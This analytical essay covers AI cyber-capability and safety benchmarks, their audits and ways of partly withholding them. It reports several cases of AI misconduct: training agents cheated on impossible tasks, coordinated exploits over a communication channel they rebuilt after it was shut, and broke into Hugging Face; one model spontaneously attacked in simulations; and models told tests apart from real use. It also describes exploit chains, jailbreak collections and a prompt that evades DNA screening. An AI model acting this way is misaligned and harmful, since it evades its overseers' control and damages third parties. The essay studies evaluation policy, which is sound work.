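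The AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software of the kind that hospitals and energy companies depend on, and encouraged teams to use language models. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams installed their systems on the organisers' cloud service and could not intervene afterwards, so a crash could end a team's chances of winning. The organisers then sent each system one software project after another. The systems earned points for finding flaws and writing patches, and had to stay within a fixed budget for computing and language models.

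DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The seven finalists together found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task, far less than a security expert's time would cost.

These totals combine seven systems, so a maintainer who installs only one should expect less. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, though the systems found 18 natural flaws as well.

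The rules of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge required finalists to publish their systems as open source. An attacker can use the part that finds flaws but has little use for the part that repairs them, so this release favours defenders more than a benchmark of break-ins does. DARPA also offered support for turning the systems into products and, with its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, a further $1.4 million in prizes for adding the technology to critical software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the finalists' source code and records of their runs, and draws lessons for putting such systems into everyday use. It is less clear how many maintainers now run one of these systems regularly. Without evidence of regular use, the contest is good evidence that automated repair works, but only weak evidence that it has made software safer.

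### From puzzles to working exploits

The best-known open benchmarks for AI agents have moved from competition puzzles towards the work of a real attacker:

| | Cybench (2024) | CyberGym (2025) | ExploitGym (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 competition challenges | 1,507 patched flaws in 188 projects | 898 tasks from patched flaws |
| What the agent must do | Recover a hidden string | Make the program crash | Turn a crash into control of the system |
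| Solutions the builders have | A solution script for every task | A crashing input for every task | Working exploits for only some tasks |
| Best score in the original paper | 17.5% | About 20% | 17.5% |
| Score reported in 2026 | Almost 100% | 83.1% | 17.5% (May) |

Cybench is now saturated. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost all the challenges the company tested it on when given up to 30 tries at each. Zhang and colleagues had released the benchmark about a year and a half earlier, partly because agents couldn't yet do difficult tasks.

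Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym. Wang and colleagues built the benchmark to test agents on real software at a realistic scale, and they packaged each task in a container so that others could test later agents and add new flaws. An agent trying to reproduce one flaw sometimes triggered a different one. Together with the team's search of current software, these accidents led to 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Running the benchmark can therefore also uncover new ways to attack software.

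*ExploitGym* tests whether an agent can turn a crash into an attack. The agent gets the source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must gain control that it shouldn't have. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs (520), the V8 engine that runs web code in Chrome (185) and the core of the Linux operating system (193). Most of the tasks on ordinary programs draw on CyberGym, an open benchmark whose builders had already collected the flaws and the inputs that trigger them. This saved ExploitGym's builders a great deal of work.

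In one V8 task, the starting input was five lines that triggered an internal check in the developers' test version but caused only a harmless error in the released version. GPT-5.4 found a way to make the released version read memory that it shouldn't, extended this to any part of memory, and then took control. GPT-5.4 could no longer do this once the researchers switched the usual protections back on.

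Each environment contains a newly generated flag that the agent can read only by breaking in. Two other AI agents then review whether the attempt used the intended flaw, and only attempts that did count toward the official score. Mythos Preview recovered 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157, and GPT-5.5 recovered 210 but used it for only 120. In the other cases, the agents mostly found a more useful flaw nearby, so the official score understates how often they broke in.

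It also overstates how often they would succeed against well-defended software, because the main test runs with standard protections switched off. The researchers reran the successful tasks with protections on:

| | Protections off | Protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |

The four weaker models had no successes left. Ordinary defences, many of them decades old, still stopped most of the attacks.

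Running the whole benchmark with GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 in total. With 120 successes, that is roughly $260 per working exploit, including the cost of failed attempts. Many criminals could afford this, but the researchers had special access to the model with its safeguards off. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

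The researchers, who include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, say that exploitation had received too little testing and that defenders can use the skill to decide which flaws are urgent. This is reasonable, since attackers use only a small share of published flaws, and a defender who knows which crashes lead to a takeover can patch those first. *CyberGym-E2E* gives a more urgent reason for testing, which is that attackers are already using AI agents. Neither argument requires the tasks to be public, since a vendor could use a private test for both purposes.

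ExploitGym also blocked its agents from most of the internet and allowed only the downloads needed for the work, a precaution that earlier teams may have thought excessive. The value of such limits became obvious in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### How fast hacking ability doubles

Scores on these benchmarks don't give a common rate of progress, because a percentage point on Cybench means something different from one on ExploitGym. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, gives the same caution and adds that such benchmarks do not estimate the probability of real incidents. It also cites UK AI Security Institute measurements of more than 30 leading systems, whose success rate on "apprentice" tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% in two years.

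A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the institute also estimates how fast the length of tasks models can complete is growing. In December 2025 it reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months.

The two measurements can be compared with a simple model. Let $h$ be a model's time horizon, here the length of task that it completes half the time. Suppose that its odds of completing a task of length $t$ are

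$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A rise from 10% to 50% takes the odds from 1 to 9 against to even, a ninefold increase. The horizon must then have grown by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$. Over 24 months, this gives a doubling time of

$$\frac{24\,\beta}{\log_2 9} \approx 7.6\,\beta \text{ months.}$$

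The doubling time is 7.6 months with $\beta = 1$, close to the institute's eight, and about 4.5 months with $\beta = 0.6$. The same test results can therefore support different doubling times, depending on how performance changes with task length. A difference of a few months between two published estimates may come from the tasks or the statistical model rather than a change in the pace of progress.

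The token budget for each attempt also matters. In the Lyptus tests, a larger budget lengthened one model's horizon by about as much as 14 months of progress would if horizons doubled every eight months. That eight-month estimate is probably out of date, because it predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which solved far more tasks in ExploitGym than any of the other models.

### Why rising scores don't settle the cause

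The rise in Cybench scores from 17.5% to nearly 100% doesn't show that the benchmark's release sped up the field, because scores can rise just as sharply without a release. On ExploitGym, a version of GPT-5.4 from March 2026 solved 54 tasks, and a version of GPT-5.5 from seven weeks later solved 120. Both models were finished before ExploitGym came out in May, so its open release can't have caused the improvement. If it had come out in February, the same scores would have looked like evidence that the release sped up progress.

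Older benchmarks may have helped. Training on public challenges improved small models in the CTF-Dojo experiment, and developers of the strongest models could have done something similar. But agents have also become better at programming in general and at working for long periods. In ExploitGym runs of up to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours. This persistence is useful for many kinds of work, and a developer could have trained it without security tasks.

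Part of the rise may also come from different test procedures. In the Mastermind experiment, repeated attempts with feedback and a trained planner more than tripled GPT-5.5's score on CyberGym tasks. A jump from 20% to 83% between two reports could therefore reflect both a better model and a procedure that gave it more help.

Private tests can rule out memorised answers as the explanation for progress. But models may still have learned a general skill from public benchmarks and applied it to private ones, so similar progress on both doesn't show that the public benchmarks made no difference.

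A developer could answer much of this question by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the public security benchmarks and material derived from them, then comparing the two on private tasks. This would be expensive with the strongest models, and removing every copy and write-up from the training data would be difficult. The experiment would be affordable with smaller models, but the result might not apply to the strongest ones, which may already have learned most of what can be learned from a few hundred old flaws.

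## What shared measurement makes possible

People who publish security benchmarks justify the risk by pointing to what others learn from them. That knowledge has at least six uses, most of which don't require the tasks to be public, so a publisher can often provide the benefit by releasing only the results and a description of the method.

| Benefit | What it requires | Do the tasks have to be public? |
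|---|---|---|
| Comparing developers | One set of tasks, run under the same conditions on every model | No |
| Checking a developer's claims | An independent tester with access to the model | No |
| Finding errors in the test | Tasks, scorer and answers, ideally with recorded attempts | Yes, or at least open to critics whom the builder didn't pick |
| Early warning for governments | Results from comparable tests over several years | No |
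| Triggers in safety policies | A valid test and a threshold set in advance | No |
| Research on defences | Realistic attacks to practise against | Often, though vetted access may be enough |

### Comparing developers and checking their claims

In 2026 Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding software flaws. Outsiders had little means of checking this claim, and a company can gain from sounding impressive or responsible. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that governments thought they needed independent verification, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got early access to the model.

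*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that AISI had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems. The model solved more than 85% of the "apprentice" tasks, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 did about as well on isolated tasks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The results partly supported Anthropic's claim, and AISI could obtain them without publishing its tasks.

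Keeping a benchmark secret even helps with this kind of check. Amin Karbasi of Cisco said in the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it.

But a private tester needs the developer's cooperation to examine a model before release. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Running an open benchmark also requires access to the model. Its advantage comes after release, when any customer can run it and publish an unflattering result.

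Many comparisons are also weaker than they look. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On a benchmark with 40 tasks, such as Cybench, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 11 points, so a ten-point lead could easily be luck. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference falls to about 3 points. Comparing two models task by task is usually more precise, and a publisher can make this possible by releasing a list of passes and failures without the tasks themselves.

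### Finding errors in the test

Finding errors is the benefit that most clearly depends on open content, and the coding benchmark SWE-bench is an example. Each task gives an agent a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the fix. The agent writes a patch, and the scorer runs tests the agent hasn't seen. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and selected 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

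In February 2026 OpenAI reported that many of the 500 were faulty after all. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the problem report never mentioned. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that gave the function another name failed.
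- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for features that the report hadn't asked for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it examined, or 59.4%. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that a strong model struggled with, but those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve them honestly, a perfect agent would score 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

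OpenAI also checked for contamination by using GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, so some of the gains near the top of the leaderboard may reflect memorization.

Outside researchers had already found that the scorer also makes the opposite mistake and accepts wrong patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the scorer runs only the test files changed in the original repair, so a patch can break something else and still pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study in which 7.8% of passing patches, on average, were incorrect. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for about half of the tasks and re-examined the patches of the 30 leading agents. About one in five "solved" patches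 were wrong. The top agent's score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place.

OpenAI had assembled SWE-bench Verified itself and could have audited it privately, but the outside researchers could not have done their work without access to the tests, the reference repairs and the agents' patches. That access also exposed small errors. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) found that all eight agents it studied failed three tasks because of the same bugs, such as one that marked correct work as unresolved, and reported the bugs to the maintainers.

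The benchmark's openness was probably only part of the cause of this contamination, although contamination is the usual objection to open benchmarks. The problem reports and repairs were public before anyone turned them into a benchmark, so keeping the benchmark private would not have kept them out of training data.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

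The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. Since strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them, no simple correction recovers the true figure.

A gated release could provide some of the same scrutiny if the builder gives access to people who are likely to find fault. Errors can also surface in a mostly private benchmark, as they did in the mathematics test FrontierMath, but outsiders then have to rely on the builder to look for and report them.

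### Warnings and triggers

AISI's work also shows how private tests can warn a government. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimated doubling time for the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete from eight months to 4.7, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long under the older estimate and 5.9 times as long under the newer one, a large difference for anyone planning defences. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

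A warning of this kind needs a tester who keeps comparable tasks for years. It also helps if the tester publishes the method, so other researchers can examine it without seeing the tasks.

A developer can also commit in advance to act on a result, for example by adding safeguards once a model passes a certain level. OpenAI has such a policy, the Preparedness Framework, and says its evaluation results inform decisions under it. A faulty benchmark could then trigger an unnecessary safeguard or, worse, fail to trigger one that is needed.

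There are several recent cases in which testing preceded a change:

- In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards. Tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, write Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*.
- In 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos because of its skill at finding flaws. It released a version to the public several months later, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*.
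- In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes its head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization.

These decisions relied on tests of unreleased models, which outsiders could not have run even with a full copy of the tasks. A public benchmark might have contributed to the evidence, but the developer's access to the model mattered much more. A published threshold would help outsiders judge whether a company had kept its word. CBS News reports a judgement that GPT-6.1 Astra had not met the bar, but mentions no numerical threshold.

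Some decisions have an even looser connection to a score. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the delay in November to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. This commitment to use judgement may be sensible, but nobody outside the company can check whether it has been met.

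### Results that changed little

On the day OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, AISI published a study of GPT-6 Astra, the version customers were already using. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks significantly more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports the finding but no resulting change to the model or its availability. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so AISI's work may have influenced the safeguards in private, but the public record doesn't show that it did.

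A company may also respond too narrowly to a warning. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a timeline of the months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Weeks before the break-in, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on impossible tasks. OpenAI found out after the activity caused an outage, repaired the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. OpenAI needed a stronger response, and another benchmark would have added little.

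It is hard to say how often test results change decisions. Companies usually announce that they are holding back a model, and newspapers report it, but there is no announcement when a worrying result leads to nothing. The known cases show that measurement can influence a release, but they probably make this seem more common than it is.

### Attacks for defenders to practise on

Researchers who build a defence have to attack it to find out whether it works. One public collection contains 1,405 jailbreak templates, which are prompts meant to get a model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A team with a new filter can run the templates against it and count how many get through. The team needs the templates themselves, because a summary of someone else's results would not show how well its own filter works.

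An attacker can use the same collection, but the additional harm is limited because these templates were already circulating. For a collection of new and effective attacks, limiting access to vetted defenders would be safer, although an unknown student or a volunteer maintaining a small project may struggle to pass the vetting.

Other defensive work needs no public store of attacks. DARPA, for example, could keep the flaws planted for its AI Cyber Challenge secret until the contest was over. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, which required access to a capable model and to its own records.

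### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

All these benefits depend on the assumption that a score measures what its name suggests. The best-known challenge to this assumption is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which asked whether the tests developers use as evidence of safety mostly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a company could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

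The researchers first gave each model a general capability score. They took its results on a set of ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and common sense, put them on a common scale, and combined them as

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

where $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised result on benchmark $j$. The weights $w_j$ come from principal component analysis, which finds the single combination along which the models differ most. For the chat models they studied, this combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by $c_i$ and by each safety score and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse. They arranged all safety scores so that higher meant safer.

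| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round refusals | −31.4% |
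| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general ability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

When a benchmark has a high correlation with capability, a higher score is poor evidence of any special effort on safety. The benchmark may still have value, because more capable models may really be better at avoiding misconceptions, and people may be safer as a result. The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, so the individual correlations may not hold for newer ones.

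Later work supports the general worry, though much depends on the test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation was negative, so the more capable models did worse. One popular bias test includes a question about who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Tests of refusal and over-refusal did measure something separate from capability.

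The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. Five independent researchers, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to say whether a recorded session of an AI agent was unsafe. Its main score is the F1 measure, which combines how many unsafe sessions the model catches with how often its alarms are correct. If a share $\pi$ of the sessions is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

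$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With $\pi = 0.527$, this is 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. The F1 score also rose strongly with general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76 on one standard test. The share of harmless sessions that a model correctly passed did not, with a correlation of only 0.16. That second figure had been 0.85 when the team had tested nine models, and it collapsed when they reached 20, so correlations from a handful of models deserve little trust. (This audit is another example of what open content allows, since the team had no institution behind it and ran the benchmarks' official code.)

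In some areas, safety hardly improves with capability. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers human rights in everyday situations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

The objection has less force against hacking benchmarks, because they are supposed to measure a capability. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the WMDP benchmark, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, rose closely with general ability. This suggests that a government could roughly estimate a dangerous capability from scores on harmless public tests. But the estimate would miss some important differences. Mythos Preview, for example, looked ordinary on AISI's easier tasks and exceptional on the long attack.

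### Saturation and the distance from real harm

Private tests become saturated too. Mythos Preview completed only one of AISI's two large attack simulations when AISI first tested it in April 2026. A month later, a newer version completed that one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

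Greg Burnham, Epoch AI's benchmarking lead, argued on an Epoch AI podcast that saturation is less alarming than people think, because a benchmark that models solve completely on the day of its release still shows what they can do. This is a reasonable point about early warning, but a saturated benchmark is less useful for comparing developers.

Even an unsaturated test gives limited assurance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean only that the tester used the wrong prompt or too small a budget, or that the model recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities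 could go undetected.

It is a mistake to treat success on a test as success in the world, and biology offers a clear example. In a study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with the model would have. But in another trial, where 153 people did laboratory work, access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the whole series of steps. Anyone who had seen only the written results would have expected a large difference. The trial can't exclude a smaller effect, though, and newer models may help more.

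AISI's simulations have a similar gap because their networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. Safety tests tend to be even more artificial. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 68% relied on isolated single exchanges with a model.

### Testers short of time and money

Some outside testers told Axios that in 2026 they got days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they ran out of attempts before they could finish a thorough evaluation. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, said these problems arose because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

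The price of a hard test is also rising. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder version of a popular security benchmark, built from serious vulnerabilities that nobody had published. To do this responsibly, he would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 40, the size of Cybench, would cost $2 million to $4 million. Nobody could responsibly release the set until maintainers had patched the vulnerabilities, and by then it would no longer be the test the client had asked for.

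Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks testing just before release is too late, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, outside testers would need access months earlier, but many now struggle to get it for a few days.

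## Releasing part of a benchmark and withholding the rest

There are six main ways of holding back part of a benchmark, and builders often combine them:

| Form of release | Use in training | Spread of the capability | Outside checking | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public design, private tasks | Developers can't practise on the tasks, but can build similar ones | Little to copy | Critics can question the method but not a particular task | The builder has to replace tasks that leak |
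| Held-out set | Developers can practise on the public part | The public part spreads as in an open release | Good for the public part, poor for the rest | Low at first, higher once the hidden part needs replacing |
| Gated release | Depends on users keeping their promises | Vetting keeps out casual misusers, but one leak is enough | Depends on who gets access | Vetting, contracts and delays for honest users |
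| Scoring by a neutral host | None, if the host runs the system itself | Little to copy | Everyone has to trust the host | The host pays for staff and computers |
| Hashed answers | Questions are usable, but checking is slow | Answers stay hidden unless someone can guess them | Anyone can check an answer, but few can tell whether the key is right | Experts must write questions with one exact answer |
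| Removal of the riskiest items | Developers can practise on what remains | The worst material stays private | Good for what remains | Expert review, and a test that may miss the ability people worry about |

All six protect more than a canary string does, because a canary string only labels files that anyone can still download.

### NIST's hidden photographs

Companies send NIST their face-recognition software, and NIST tests it on photographs they never see. Truong and colleagues report that NIST often keeps the images secret even after a test has ended, so that nobody can tune the next version of their software to them. Any vendor can take part, and NIST publishes the protocols and detailed results, including how often programs mistake one person for another and whether the errors differ between demographic groups.

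Because NIST doesn't release its pictures, others can't copy them and add masks or gender labels, as people did with Labeled Faces in the Wild.

A neutral host doesn't stop companies from competing, because a vendor still gets a score, has good reason to want a better one, and can show it to customers. The host prevents training on the test and copying from it, but judging by TREC, ImageNet and CASP, much of the acceleration probably remains. That is a serious limitation for a publisher whose main worry is a capability arriving too early.

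NIST's arrangement is also hard to reproduce for the largest AI models. A face-recognition company gives NIST its software, so the photographs stay with NIST. Testing a closed AI model means sending the questions to its developer. Truong and colleagues point out that the developer can log them and that they may later end up in training data. In a hacking test, the log would also contain the agent's commands and the target's replies, giving the developer a fairly complete record of the exercise.

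Even a small chance of a leak adds up over repeated evaluations. If each evaluation exposes the withheld tasks with probability $q$, they stay secret through $m$ evaluations with probability $(1-q)^m$. With $q = 2\%$, the chance that they are still secret falls to about 49% after 35 evaluations. Open-weight models avoid this particular problem because a tester can run them offline.

### Hidden tasks and the developer's incentives

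Truong and colleagues recommend publishing a benchmark's design but keeping its content, including its scoring thresholds, private. One of their reasons is contamination, and they cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

They also draw on economic models of incentives, including work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on rewards whose exact formula the worker doesn't know. A simple example shows the idea. Suppose a developer divides one unit of effort between attack skills ($x$) and repair skills ($1-x$), and its reward is the square root of the effort spent on whichever skill the benchmark scores. If the developer knows that only attack counts, it sets $x = 1$. If it thinks that either skill is equally likely to count, it maximises

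$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{x} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1-x}$$

which is largest at $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Hiding the formula makes the developer work on both.

The result depends on the square root, which makes the developer averse to risk. If the reward equalled the effort, every division of effort would earn an average of one half, and the developer would have no reason to spread its work. Truong and colleagues mention this condition, and also say that the result assumes developers know more about their own strengths than the test's builder does.

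Withholding part of a benchmark is mostly meant to prevent gaming, which means raising a score without improving the ability. That is the right aim for ordinary skills, but when a skill is dual-use, the publisher also worries about real improvement. A developer who can't memorise the answers to a hacking test has to make the model better at hacking to raise its score. Keeping tasks private makes the score more trustworthy, but it reduces the danger only to the extent that the tasks, if public, would have been useful to an attacker or as practice material.

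The proposal has little empirical support so far. Truong and colleagues describe five tests, including the SAT and NIST's, and classify each by how much of its content and design is public. These cases show that releasing some material and withholding the rest can work for decades, but not that it gives better results than openness would have given in the same field.

### Trust, conflicts of interest and unequal access

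People outside the organisation that runs a private test can't repeat it or look at the questions a model got wrong, so they have to trust the organisation. That is easier with a government agency than with a company that sells to some of the developers.

Scale AI is the clearest example of a conflict of interest, because it sells training data to AI developers and also runs SEAL, a set of leaderboards with private tasks. Truong and colleagues warn that these tasks may resemble the data Scale AI has sold, which would give its customers an advantage even if no questions leaked. The people who write the training data may also judge the models' answers. Scale AI publishes its general methods and excludes models that may have seen the prompts through earlier requests, but neither measure would reveal whether the tasks resemble the training data.

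Developers can have unequal access to a benchmark even when its rules are public. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and ranks models by which answer they prefer. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the strongest result. If all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would have put the best score about two standard errors above the true level on average. The versions presumably differed in quality, so luck wouldn't account for the whole advantage, but a developer allowed only one attempt could not have gained it.

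Some researchers argue that benchmarks should be entirely public because any hidden part favours insiders, and that builders should deal with contamination by continually adding new tasks. This policy is reasonable for a test of arithmetic or translation, but a poor one for a test about biological weapons, where every new batch of good questions would put more dangerous material permanently online.

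A less drastic remedy is to let independent auditors examine the private tasks, ideally ones the developers don't pay. Private tests also need regular maintenance. Truong and colleagues recommend rotating the hidden tasks or generating new ones, which requires continued spending and so favours builders with steady funding.

### Public questions that stop short of the danger

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes a public test of hazardous knowledge called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Earlier tests of this kind were private and covered few scenarios, which limited research into reducing misuse, according to the paper's abstract. The builders wanted a test that any research group could use, without publishing instructions for attackers.

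The WMDP benchmark's developers first worked out how an attack might proceed in each field, then wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of the hazardous knowledge. They produced 3,668 four-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Experts then reviewed the questions and withheld the ones they considered especially hazardous, according to the Center for AI Safety's page on *The WMDP Benchmark*. Lawyers advised on US export controls.

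The main defensive use of the questions is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge. The builders developed a method called RMU, which alters the model's internal representations (the patterns of numbers it computes while processing text). RMU lowered scores on WMDP while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

Unlearning based on the public material also removed the knowledge models needed to answer the withheld questions. Public material can therefore serve as a proxy for more dangerous material, at least when the same team has written both sets with the same attacks in mind.

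A low score needs careful reading, because a model can guess. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \quad \text{so} \quad k = \frac{4s-1}{3}$$

A score of 40% then means the model knows about 20% of the answers, and a score of 25% is consistent with knowing none. Even 25% doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, since the model might hold it in a form these questions don't bring out. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that WMDP mainly measures knowledge and doesn't test whether a model can carry out an attack.

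Researchers were still using the WMDP questions two years later, when *ICCU* (2026) tested a newer unlearning method on them and used about 14,000 general questions from MMLU to check whether the method damaged other knowledge. Someone who wanted a model to know more about weapons could also use WMDP to check whether extra training had worked. But they would learn little from the questions themselves, and groups working on safeguards can run the test without asking permission, so the benefit of releasing the questions seems to outweigh the risk.

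### Leaving out one prompt

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) published most of *ABC-Bench*, a biology benchmark for AI agents, but omitted the prompt for one of its three tasks. That task tests whether an agent can get a DNA order past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. The two published prompts ask the agent to design pieces of DNA that a laboratory can join together and to write a program for a liquid-handling robot.

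They acknowledge that publishing such an evaluation may draw attention to a dangerous idea. They defend publication by saying that the tasks test capabilities already documented in the public literature. This defence fits the first two tasks but not the screening task, which they say elsewhere in the paper has no published protocol and requires a creative solution. The case for publication therefore depends more on the omission than their general defence suggests.

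The missing prompt is also sensitive because, apart from anything it may contain about biology, it can get several widely available models to comply with a dual-use request. The team had worded it to hide the purpose of the task. Three of the eight models recognised the dual-use problem and refused every time, and a fourth refused in 90% of cases, but the other four mostly complied.

Readers still learn the main result, which is that human experts averaged 22% on the screening task and the best model scored 78%. However, the experts worked from an earlier version of the prompts, which contained more hints than the version given to the models. Readers can compare the versions and judge how much this mattered for the two published tasks, but not for the screening task, where the result is most worrying.

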